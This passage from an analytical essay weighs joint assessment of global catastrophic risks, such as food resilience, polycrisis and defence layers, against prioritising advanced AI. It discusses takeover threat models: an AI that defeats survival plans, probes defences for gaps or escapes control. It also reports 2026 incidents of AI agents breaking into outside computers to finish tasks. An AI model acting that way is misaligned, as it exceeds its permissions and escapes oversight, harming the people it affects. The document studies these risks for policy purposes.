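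Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past societies have recovered from collapse. She points out that a crisis in one region can now quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread but a weaker one to expect it to last, because most economies began to recover from the pandemic within a year or two. A worldwide collapse would also probably shut down data centres, and with them many of the AI systems that helped cause it, though survivors would still face hunger and conflict.

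The case that a catastrophe would be permanent is stronger when society keeps functioning. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds or workers went on strike. A regime with automated weapons and factories would be less vulnerable to either. But nobody has shown that such a regime would last forever. Its leaders could still fight among themselves or lose a war to another country.

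In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that reduces it. In his view, they imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, protest and change the rules. This criticism is a little too strong in Kasirzadeh's case, because she allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account their resistance leads governments to increase surveillance, so this example doesn't answer his main objection.

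Opposition makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before anyone has built it. If he is right, the gradual scenarios may understate both people's ability to change course and the violence that could break out when they try.

### Do AI's benefits cancel the harms?

Bales notes that AI might improve cyber defence, detect fraudulent emails, create new jobs and help governments work better. He sets these benefits aside because he wants to describe the scenarios that go most severely wrong, where he expects the harms to dominate. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how AI could fail, but not in an estimate of how likely failure is. Bales accepts that a full evaluation of his model would have to consider the benefits.

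His argument would be weaker if AI helped hospitals treat more patients and tax offices collect more revenue, because society would then have more capacity to deal with other problems. But who receives AI's benefits matters more than their total size. A large rise in company profits doesn't help an overloaded public hospital unless a government taxes the profits and spends the money there.

AI's benefits are a much weaker answer to gradual disempowerment, because they also drive it. People hand over work and decisions to AI when it is cheaper, faster or better than they are, so they have reason to hand over more as it becomes more useful. Cheap goods and good medical care would make life better, but they wouldn't restore people's ability to change society's direction if they came to dislike it.

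### Do the assumptions fit 2026?

Bales's assumption about dispersed power still looks reasonable. Several companies in the United States and China build advanced models, and the two governments have begun talks on AI because neither can control the technology alone. But most leading developers are in those two countries, so power is spread more among rivals than across the world's population.

Bales's assumption about the pace of change is harder to defend. At the time, he called the cyber skills of language models "rudimentary", but in 2026 AI agents broke into outside computers in several incidents. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing the time between important changes in AI with the time people need to assess each change and respond. The trial with biology novices is an example of this lag, because newer models had overtaken the ones it tested by the time the results appeared. Such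 a lag doesn't prove that safeguards have failed, since existing rules may cover the new models and companies can delay a release. Bales was also ruling out transformations within weeks, days or hours, and progress in 2026 has not been that fast.

Bales also assumed that agents would not have unlimited goals or use radically unexpected strategies to pursue harmless-looking ones. The same incidents bear on the second assumption, because an agent that breaks into outside computers to complete a task comes closer to using such a strategy. They don't show that any system has unlimited goals.

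If Bales's assumptions fail because change is faster or agents are more ambitious, a sudden takeover would be more likely, and society might face it after only a few years of accumulated harm. Bales notes that even a short period in which his assumptions hold could matter if it affects how well people cope with what comes next.

### What a test of one model misses

AI companies and government testers mostly examine one model at a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. These tests are essential for detecting dangers that come from a single system's abilities. But if catastrophe can also come from many interacting harms, a model could pass every test and still add to the risk.

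Suppose a thousand hospitals, banks and power companies replace staff with a model that is reliable and refuses dangerous requests. They would all be exposed to any flaw that the testers missed. Thousands of people would lose their jobs, and after a few years hardly anyone would remember how to do the work without the model. Testing the model would not reveal these problems, because they depend on how many organisations use it and which staff and skills they give up.

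An assessor would therefore also need to look at society. Useful measures might include how many essential services depend on the same model, whether staff could run those services without it, what share of national income goes to wages, and whether voters and courts can still reverse decisions made with AI. *Dimensional Characterization* likewise says that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control comes after a model's release, and concerns how people integrate AI into society and whether they can still meet their basic needs. Bales provisionally prioritizes limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate.

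Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, while a central authority oversees the development of the most advanced AI. But the effects of many small disruptions may be too complex to track. She replies that a simpler picture would miss real complexity, and that monitoring could reveal early warning signs. This is a reason to monitor, but it doesn't show that monitoring would work. Nobody has yet established what level of unemployment, distrust or dependence on AI would be dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds to future research.

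Without such thresholds, the accumulative hypothesis is hard to test. Its supporters could treat almost any social problem as another step towards collapse, and any recovery as temporary. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing predictions, for instance that regions where more services depend on a single AI provider will take longer to recover from ordinary blackouts and cyberattacks. If those regions recovered as quickly as others, that would count against the hypothesis.

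## How could joint assessment improve priorities?

Governments and charities can't afford everything that might prevent a catastrophe. Supporters of joint assessment make five main arguments that it would help these funders choose. All five face serious objections, and some are much more relevant to advanced AI than others.

### Counting indirect effects

A study of a single risk may count only the harm that the hazard causes directly and miss its effects on other risks, such as the effect of a great-power war on the safety of AI. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) illustrates the problem with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A bomb at another airport had killed nobody, but it led controllers to send so many planes to Tenerife that parked aircraft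 blocked the usual route to the runway. Pilots had to taxi along the runway itself, and one plane hit another while taking off.

However, specialists may already include such effects in their estimates, and adding them again would count them twice. It is also unclear where to stop adding effects. Inequality, mistrust and weak institutions affect almost every risk, and a list of every such connection doesn't help anyone set priorities.

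Even a correct estimate of the total risk from AI can hide useful ways to reduce it. A funder can't tell from that figure how far the risk would fall if diplomats prevented a war. But knowing that the two risks are linked only helps if somebody estimates the size of the effect and the cost of preventing the war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether an extra dollar does more good when spent on a specific risk, a group of risks, or an underlying condition such as bad global governance.

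### Finding measures that work against several catastrophes

The best-known shared measure is a resilient food supply, one that could feed people through several years of very poor harvests. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and others estimated that after a large war between the United States and Russia, global calorie production could fall by about 90% within three or four years. A very large volcanic eruption would probably cool the planet less and for a shorter time, but could still ruin harvests on several continents. In 1816, the year after Tambora erupted in Indonesia, cold weather destroyed crops in parts of Europe and North America.

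The world's cereal stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's use, so in the worst case they would last less than four months. Farmers could make them last longer by slaughtering animals that eat grain, since livestock consume about a third of the calories in the world's crops. They could also plant hardier crops and move production towards the tropics. Researchers have proposed growing seaweed, turning wood into sugar, and feeding natural gas to bacteria that produce protein. Most of these methods already work on some scale, but nobody has expanded them quickly during a global crisis.

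Joint assessment can change whether work that reduces deaths from more than one kind of catastrophe gets funded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a food programme would save 10 million lives on average by reducing deaths after a nuclear war, and 8 million by reducing deaths after eruptions. If another project of the same cost would save 15 million, a nuclear office and a volcano office would each reject the programme. An office responsible for both risks would fund it, because it would save 18 million in total.

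Avin and colleagues warned, though, that a measure is not a priority just because it is relevant to several risks. Preventing a nuclear war would save the people in the cities as well as those who would later starve. But diplomats may fail to prevent a war, and nobody can yet prevent a large eruption, so there is a good case for also spending something on food.

Whether resilient food would help in a catastrophe caused by AI depends on how AI caused it. If a false warning from an AI system started a nuclear war, people would need the same food as after any other nuclear war. If a cyberattack shut down power grids for months, stored grain would help, but factories making protein from gas might stop. If AI slowly took over the economy and people lost their influence, extra food production would do almost nothing, because production would not be the problem. It would also do very little against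 a superintelligent system trying to kill everyone.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to sort shared measures. A hazard must get past three layers of defence to cause human extinction. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all. Response makes it less likely to grow into a global catastrophe. Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The chance of extinction from one hazard is therefore a product:

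p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of these halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one people can halve the most times with the money available. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, once a large asteroid hits the Earth, people can do little to stop the disaster from becoming global, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

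Suppose that a nuclear war with severe cooling has a c of 5%, a g of 50% and an e of 2%. The risk of extinction is then 0.05%, and a food programme that halves e lowers it to 0.025%. Now suppose that a runaway AI system has a c of 5%, a g of 80% and an e of 90%, for a risk of 3.6%. If the system could find and destroy the food stores, the programme would not lower e or the risk. Safety work that halved c would lower the risk to 1.8%.

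An AI system that deliberately kills people is an example of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an agency risk. Unlike dust from an eruption, an intelligent opponent can anticipate a survival plan and defeat it. They also expect that such a system could become dangerous in very few steps, leaving people little time to respond. In 2020 they classed its origin as "unseen", meaning that the people creating the risk don't realise it exists. That label fits less well now that AI companies test for dangerous behaviour. A loss of control today would be closer to what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an accident, which developers foresee as possible and can take specific steps to prevent.

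The layers suggest the following rough judgements about shared measures:

| Shared measure | Main layer | Could it help with wars, pandemics or blackouts that AI causes? | Could it help against a runaway AI system? | Could it help against gradual loss of human influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better relations between great powers | Prevention | Yes | Yes, by reducing pressure to rush development | Partly, by making joint limits easier to agree |
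| Better collective decisions | Prevention and response | Yes | Yes, if people act early enough | Yes |
| Manual controls for power and water | Response | Yes | Only while people can still contain it | Partly, by keeping human skills in use |
| Resilient food | Response and resilience | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| Isolated refuges | Resilience | Yes | Only if the system could not reach them | No |

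Measures that work before a catastrophe are more likely to help against the most extreme AI risks than those that help survivors afterwards. Helping survivors could still be useful, because an AI system could be dangerous without being able to find every refuge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that refuges that keep working after infrastructure and society break down might help even against a deliberate attempt to kill everyone.

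Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that better collective decisions would help reduce risks whatever their source, much as a pole helps a tightrope walker stay balanced whatever the disturbance. In experiments they cite, groups that did well at one kind of task also tended to do well at others, and a single common factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. How members interacted, such as whether they took equal turns to speak, mattered more than their individual skill.

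These results come from small groups, so they are weak evidence about how to improve a government or an international treaty. Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that research has not yet produced a method for building a good group. Better collective decisions could also help an AI company build a dangerous system faster, so it matters which groups improve and what they are trying to achieve.

### Exposing remedies that move risk elsewhere

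Joint assessment can also identify a remedy that reduces one risk but increases another, as solar geoengineering might if a collapse interrupted it. Cremer and Kemp, in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, call the danger posed by a remedy itself "response risk". Their main concern is that people who fear human extinction will accept almost anything that promises to prevent it.

Cremer and Kemp point to emergency powers, which governments often keep long after the emergency. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give the president alone the power to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, because governments may have used them most where the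 situation was already worse in ways the researchers could not measure.

Nick Bostrom has described a system of constant surveillance that could stop individuals from using a future technology to destroy civilisation. Everyone would wear cameras and microphones, and officials would watch for dangerous behaviour. A specialist in terrorism might judge the system only by how many attacks it would stop. Cremer and Kemp object that an authoritarian government could take over the system and might create a permanent dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

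But nearly every remedy has a conceivable side effect, and people who oppose a policy can use this to delay it indefinitely. A government that had to study how each new AI rule might affect wars, pandemics and the climate would pass very few rules. Delay has risks too, so a fair comparison would estimate the total risk with and without the remedy, and focus on side effects large enough to change the decision.

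Some remedies need much less of this scrutiny than others. Cox (2022), in *Effective Altruism Risks Perpetuating a (Severely) Harmful Worldview*, argues that separate responses to connected crises may be ineffective or even harmful, but finds it hard to see how technical work on controlling AI could fail to help reduce the risk from AI. This is a significant concession from a critic of separate responses, though perhaps slightly too generous, because companies might release more powerful systems sooner if better control methods made them overconfident.

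### Preparing for catastrophes nobody has specified

Lists of risks can only include dangers that somebody has thought of, and the one Manheim describes in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* is easy to leave out because it has no single cause. He builds on Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which white balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse even if nobody draws a black ball, because the accumulation of white and grey ones can make the whole system fragile. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse eventually becomes almost certain.

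A system that needs all its parts is more likely to fail the more parts it has, just as total risk grows with the number of independent catastrophes. If a system has ten such parts, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 9.6% chance of failing that year. With a hundred parts, the chance is 63%. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and a single server failure can affect thousands of farms at once.

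Manheim says his hypothesis would be wrong if new technology started to make every vital system more robust, instead of just more efficient. It would also be wrong if societies became so rich that they could easily afford spare capacity, as long as new competition did not use up the extra wealth, or if engineers became good enough at finding hidden weaknesses to fix them in time.

A collapse would also require people to depend on complex systems that they could not replace with simpler ones. Failures would also have to be rare enough for this dependence to build up unnoticed, and then spread from one system to the next or strike many at once. Moderate spending on safety could therefore make matters worse by preventing the small failures that would have warned people about a large one. Companies have too little reason to spend more, because a company that goes bankrupt doesn't pay for the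 damage its failure does to everyone else.

The calculation leaves out backups, a serious weakness in an argument for inevitable collapse. If each of the hundred parts had an independent backup with the same 1% chance of failing, the system's chance of failure would fall from 63% to about 1%. Manheim accepts that engineers have made computer networks robust this way, but points out that backups often share a hidden weakness. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against supply problems, yet after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

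It is also hard to know how much to spend on guarding against an unspecified catastrophe. Manheim doesn't say how likely or important this danger is compared with others, so a government can't use his hypothesis to decide whether to move money from AI safety to stronger supply chains. More modestly, he recommends looking for fragility, making cheap improvements, and investing in technologies that increase resilience. He agrees with Bostrom that limits on technology and effective global governance could help, but he sees no benefit here in policing people with dangerous aims, because this kind of collapse can happen without them.

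### Widening the choice of scenarios and experts

The remaining argument is that separate assessments reflect the interests of the people who make them. Cremer and Kemp note that the main research centres on existential risk are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the field's funding comes from very rich donors. They think the field's leading approach rests on moral views that few people share, including the view that failing to develop advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and the field usually relies on a narrower version of it.

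They also object to asking whether each hazard could kill everyone. They think this question favours dangers like AI, where people can imagine a complete path to extinction that nobody can rule out, over dangers like climate change, where data limit what people can imagine. They would instead ask how much each process raises the overall chance of extinction, including by making societies more vulnerable.

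The usual distinction between direct and indirect risks is not much help in setting priorities. Suppose a virus spreads around the world by air, governments stop most transport to contain it, and a drought turns the resulting shortages into a famine. Calling the pandemic the direct risk and the drought a minor factor would be arbitrary if both were necessary for the famine. Some people also apply different standards to different risks. They take the danger of rapidly self-improving AI seriously without knowing exactly how it would kill people, but dismiss a climate-related collapse unless somebody can describe every step.

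Simple models, however, produce clear conclusions that other researchers can check, whereas a model that includes everything may only produce a vague sense that everything is connected. Even Cox's account of a "polycrisis" drew the objection that the term is nebulous. To justify its complexity, a more complicated model should produce an important result that a simpler one missed.

Adding more kinds of experts doesn't guarantee better estimates. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. That result assumes that members can recognise a better answer when they see one. Nobody can do this for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and people who know little about AI may add errors.

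The case for diversity is stronger for identifying scenarios and for deciding which risks are worth taking. People with different backgrounds may think of scenarios that AI researchers have missed, and ordinary citizens have as much right as experts to make those decisions. That is why Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from moral questions about which futures are desirable, and to put major proposals to citizens' assemblies.

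A government that followed their advice might rank AI lower and still regulate it more strictly. They doubt the evidence that AI is the largest existential risk, but they also criticise Toby Ord for favouring research on making advanced AI safe over delaying, stopping or democratically controlling its development.

Cox makes a similar criticism of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. Cox argues that the movement's preference for separate, measurable projects makes it likely to overlook connected crises and strengthens habits of thought that helped cause them. Cox offers little evidence of how large this effect is, but argues that even a small chance of such serious harm deserves attention. Cremer and Kemp criticise existential risk researchers for relying on the same kind of reasoning.

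### The all-hazards approach

Emergency planners already use an all-hazards approach, which means preparing for effects that many hazards share instead of planning for each hazard alone. A city needs shelters, water and a way to reach its residents after a flood, an earthquake or a chemical leak. Rumtin Sepasspour has argued for extending this approach to global catastrophic risk. He co-founded Global Shield, an advocacy organisation that presses governments to reduce that risk as a whole.

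The approach has a political advantage. An office responsible for every large hazard always has work to do, so a government is less likely to close it than to close a pandemic office a few years after a pandemic. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act follows similar logic by requiring one assessment and a strategy for six risks. The Act's value will depend on whether the strategy changes what agencies buy, practise and fund.

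The weakness of an all-hazards plan for AI is that the effects disasters share appear mostly after a disaster has begun. It would help with a blackout or pandemic caused by AI, but would do little to stop a company from building a system it can't control. Supporters can answer that the office could also work on prevention, for example by watching for new dangers and making sure one official is responsible for each. The office would still need AI specialists to decide what such a company must do.

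### A test for joint assessment

Joint assessment adds something to a decision only if it changes the ranking of risks or projects, the measures available, or their timing. To check for such changes, an analyst can write down what a government would do based on separate studies, then account for the interactions between risks and see what differs.

The ranking changes in the food example, where a programme that neither office would have chosen alone becomes the best use of the money. The available measures can also change, for example in New Zealand. The country produces far more food than its people need, so a study of harvests alone might find little danger. But lorries carry much of that food, and the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022. A study that included fuel could therefore recommend emergency fuel stocks, which would also help in a war or a pandemic that stopped imports.

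Timing can matter just as much, since a vaccine factory may take longer to build than an AI model that could help people make a virus. A pandemic specialist who ignored AI might plan the factory for the next decade. A government that knew both schedules would start building now and ask the model's developers to delay it or restrict access until the factory was ready.

Many joint assessments would fail this test. An analyst could draw forty arrows between AI, inequality, war and climate change, and a funder who studied the diagram could still support the same projects in the same order. The analyst can make this less likely by identifying in advance which arrows would change the plan if they turned out to be strong, and estimating those first.

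## How could joint assessment draw attention away from advanced AI?

People who regard advanced AI as by far the greatest danger fear that a joint assessment will spread attention over many risks when AI needs most of it. They can draw on six arguments, each of which could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Equal space for unequal risks

Joint reports often give each risk a chapter. By Toby Ord's estimates, AI accounts for about three-quarters of the combined existential risk from AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In a report with one chapter on each, AI would get a quarter of the space, and an official who only skimmed the contents might assume the four were about equally dangerous. People already seem inclined to treat risks too equally, as participants did in the budget experiment by Elga and two colleagues.

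However, the length of a chapter mostly depends on how much there is to explain, and funders don't have to divide their budgets in proportion to page counts. Authors could also print an estimate of each risk beside its chapter title, though they would have to decide whose estimate to use. If the space for AI and nuclear weapons were divided in proportion to the superforecasters' forecasts in the 2022 tournament, AI would get about a third of it using their forecasts of catastrophe, but more than four-fifths using their forecasts of extinction. So a critic of equal space must first defend a particular estimate and explain why catastrophe or extinction should count for more.

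### A threat that adapts to defences

Unlike an eruption, an AI system with its own goals could study people's defences and look for a gap. Suppose engineers have secured 19 of the 20 routes into the computers that run a power grid. This removes nearly all the danger from a fault that strikes one route at random, because it has a 95% chance of striking a secured one. It removes almost none of the danger from an attacker who can try all 20 routes, because the attacker will find the open one.

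A planner who counts general resilience as preparation for every hazard may overestimate how well prepared a country is for advanced AI. The government might then spend money on shelters and generators and believe it had dealt with AI as well.

But human enemies adapt too, and armies and computer-security teams have long planned for this by, for example, keeping some defences secret and paying people to attack their own systems. These methods might fail against a superintelligent system but still work against a less capable one. Many AI catastrophes would also involve no opponent, such as the slow build-up of harms described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. General resilience is a sensible remedy for that. This difference is a good reason to assess a hostile system and a gradual breakdown separately, but not to leave either out of a joint assessment.

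### Waiting for better evidence

On its own, RAND's advice to plan for the risks for which there is enough evidence would put small asteroids ahead of losing control of AI. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable when early, minor disasters can provide it. But if an AI system could take control permanently, conclusive evidence might come only from the catastrophe itself.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that thin evidence is a poor reason to set aside the existential risk from AI. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". His principle is that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. In a comparison he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while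 criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person. In both cases, the harm an error would do determines who has to prove what. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk from AI needs an extremely strong case, whereas those who want people to take it seriously need a much weaker one.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned six months before the launch that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail, and the night before, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

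Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard for AI that could threaten the whole species. About one flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and he offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The superforecasters, who were the less worried group in the tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is 38,000 times as high.

Taken literally, though, the principle is unworkable. If a 1 in 100,000 risk is acceptable when seven lives are at stake, the same number of expected deaths among 8 billion people would require a risk of about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that any powerful technology was that safe. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets his victim's money by promising an enormous reward. However unlikely he is to keep the promise, he can always make the reward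 large enough to compensate. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable, but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

His argument justifies including AI among the risks that governments study, but it can't show where AI ranks among them, because the superforecasters' figure for extinction from nuclear weapons, 0.074%, is also thousands of times above his limit. He also doesn't want AI's long-term dangers to displace other subjects. He thinks limited money is a reason to study short-term and long-term risks from AI together, because specialists who work apart may waste effort.

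RAND's advice also looks less like postponement once the research and adaptable plans its team recommended count as action. For instance, a government could decide now which test results would lead it to restrict a model. This would not help if a system became dangerous without failing any test, but it is much better than waiting for a disaster.

### Smaller dangers under the same name

A risk register may include AI and still miss the danger that most worries some researchers, which is that people could lose control of an advanced system. The World Economic Forum's AI category covers effects on jobs as well as threats to security, and the Global Challenges Foundation's specialist wrote only about military AI. Suppose a ministry has a single entry for AI in its register, and officials respond to it with labels for fake videos and courses for workers who lose their jobs. The entry changes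 from red to green, although nobody has asked what would happen if people lost control. Leaving AI off the register might have been better, because somebody could then have noticed that it was missing.

Attention can shift away from advanced AI just as easily when people study AI alone. The *Nature* editorial did not compare AI with wars or pandemics, but it still urged readers to concentrate on AI's present harms. Studying AI separately therefore offers little protection. A better safeguard is to give each kind of danger its own entry, as RAND's researchers did when they treated unaligned artificial general intelligence separately from AI's effects on existing risks.

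Work on smaller harms can also help with larger ones. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who point out that decisions about a technology today can heavily constrain later choices. If a law requires companies to report chatbot failures, the government gains inspectors, legal powers and contacts at the companies, all of which it would need to deal with a more dangerous system. But the benefit depends on what the law covers. Inspectors who check only for offensive content may learn very little about whether a model can escape human control.

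### A word that could mean everything

Some critics make the same complaint about the whole idea of a polycrisis. The word became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, where the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it as "just history happening". Drezner (2023) is more sympathetic. In *Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?*, he accepts that a more connected world could suffer a more connected catastrophe, but he thinks the term "distracts more than it adds".

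Drezner points out that a European war, a pandemic, high inflation and a populist challenge to democracy describe the world of about 1920 almost as well as that of recent years. His main objection is to the assumption that crises usually make each other worse. Its supporters say that complex systems are unpredictable, so Drezner thinks they have no right to assume which way the effects will go. He gives two examples of one crisis easing another. China's long COVID-19 lockdowns damaged its economy, but lower Chinese demand helped to hold down inflation elsewhere. And when Russia cut off energy exports to Europe, an unusually mild winter, probably connected to climate change, reduced the energy Europeans needed for heating.

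However, two cases can't show whether calming effects are more common than harmful ones. Drezner also compares supporters of the idea to Thomas Malthus, who wrongly predicted that population would far outgrow the food supply. They reject the comparison, and most of the links they describe, such as those between a bank failure and a housing slump, have nothing to do with population.

Drezner also worries about how the word "polycrisis" affects people who hear it. Diagrams with dozens of crises and arrows can make prevention look hopeless, and people may stop trying. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, some sceptics worry that politicians will use the word to explain problems away without seriously looking for new solutions.

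A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a related objection to Cox's essay *Effective Altruism Risks Perpetuating a Harmful Worldview*. The commenter found the idea of a polycrisis "a bit nebulous" and asked whether there had ever been a time without several loosely connected crises. They also suggested that the worst moments in history tend to be "monocrises", in which one problem outweighs all the others, as world war did in 1939 and the pandemic did in March 2020. If so, describing risks as a polycrisis could be particularly unsuitable for advanced AI, because people used to seeing many entangled problems may be slow to recognise one that dominates the rest. Cox replied that polycrises are not new, but that focusing on the connections is still useful. He would count the pandemic as part of a polycrisis because of its economic effects.

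The term's defenders have tried to make it more precise. Lawrence (2022), in *'Polycrisis' may be a buzzword*, argued that people need to think more carefully about what it means, and the model of stresses, triggers and crises that he and his colleagues published in 2024 was one result. Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Polycrisis*, concede that the word's lack of precision has become more obvious as more people use it. They answer the charge that it adds nothing by comparing it with older terms from disaster studies:

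| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading disaster | One event sets off others nearby and soon afterwards | The earthquake, tsunami and nuclear meltdowns in Japan in 2011 |
| Compound disaster | Separate events strike at the same time and worsen each other | Locust swarms in East Africa during COVID-19 |
| Recurring acute disasters | One place suffers a series of disasters over several years | Hurricanes, drought and earthquakes in Puerto Rico from 2017 to 2020 |

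In East Africa, for example, the pandemic interrupted supplies of pesticides and equipment while Kenya faced its worst locust invasion in 70 years. Mark and colleagues use "polycrisis" to mean a lasting condition in which all three kinds of disaster become more frequent, reinforce each other and spread across borders, not a fourth kind of disaster.

This is clearer than "many bad things at once", but it doesn't remove Drezner's worry. Mark and colleagues describe the polycrisis as "now-permanent" because some damage to the climate and ecosystems is irreversible. A government can't use a permanent condition to decide when to act or what to do first. Their emphasis on the environment also fits advanced AI poorly, since people could lose control of an AI system even if the climate and ecosystems were healthy.

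The defenders don't agree about when a crisis starts, either. Lawrence and his colleagues say a crisis begins when a system leaves its usual state and causes harm. Mark and colleagues say it begins earlier, when risk is rising and people must make urgent decisions. Advanced AI could arguably already be a crisis under the second definition, but not under the first.

Even so, a vague word like "polycrisis" may not take much attention from AI. Manheim thinks that easily imagined scenarios already receive more attention than complicated combinations of failures. If he is right, a takeover by a hostile machine attracts more attention than almost any polycrisis, and people who study how risks interact have more reason to worry about neglect than people who study AI.

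### The order in which technologies arrive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that the order in which humanity develops dangerous technologies can affect the total risk. If superintelligent AI comes first and behaves well, it could help people manage the technologies that follow, but if it comes last, humanity must survive the others without its help and then survive AI too.

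McAleese calls a deliberate attempt to develop advanced AI before the other dangers arrive the "reordering strategy". We can roughly estimate its possible benefit from Ord's risk figures, which are 10% for AI and about 8% for other new technologies combined. If the other dangers come first, the total risk is 1 − 0.92 × 0.9, or 17.2%. If AI comes first and a well-behaved system then prevents all the others, the total risk is 10%.

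The strategy has a serious drawback, because developing AI sooner leaves less time to make it safe. If each year of research lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, as McAleese guessed, getting AI seven years earlier would raise its risk from 10% to 17% and cancel almost all of the advantage. He prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which is slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Countries might then delay both AI and engineered viruses while scientists worked on safety and vaccines, though this would take a lot of cooperation.

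People can accept Bostrom's point about order without wanting to speed up AI. If AI will settle how the other risks turn out, work on those risks matters mainly for the years before it arrives. The sooner it comes, the less such work can achieve compared with work on AI itself. The argument's strength therefore depends on forecasts, and those made in 2026 differ by decades:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate |
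|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
| Sentinel, a forecasting group | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown | 2039 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

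The milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. An AI system that can replace programmers might still be years from outperforming people at everything. The forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's estimate had been late 2029 three months earlier, and the project's next update moved its dates slightly closer again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters. Almost all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

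Sentinel gives a range of 2028 to 2050 around its estimate, which covers all three dates in the table. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expect AGI later, but many of them still consider AI important. Among those who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none of their forecasts is especially reliable. AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but the forecasts neither establish it nor rule it out.

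A simple calculation shows how the argument weakens as the date moves back. Suppose the 8% risk from other new technologies is spread evenly over a hundred years from 2026, and superintelligent AI ends it on arrival. A government can either halve that risk until then or, for the same money, cut the 10% risk from AI by a tenth. The figures below are in percentage points:

| Superintelligent AI arrives in | Other risk before then | Gain from halving it | Gain from cutting AI risk by a tenth |
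|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2039 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 2050 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 1 |

The work on AI does about twelve times as much good as the other work if AI arrives in 2028, but about the same amount if it arrives in 2050. An early arrival reduces the value of slow projects even more. A vaccine factory that opens in 2036 would be too late to help if AI arrived in 2028, but would have 14 years of use if AI arrived in 2050.

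The calculation assumes that the other risks don't affect how AI is developed. *An entire category of risks is undervalued by EA* argues instead that the political and economic effects of climate change, pandemics and conflicts could shape how people develop powerful technologies over the next 10 to 30 years. McAleese similarly suggests that severe climate change could leave people desperate enough to try almost any promising technology. If the other crises affect who builds superintelligent AI and how carefully, preventing them is partly work on AI risk. But this argument also depends on AI taking long enough to arrive, because a slow process such as warming can have little effect on a technology that arrives in two years.

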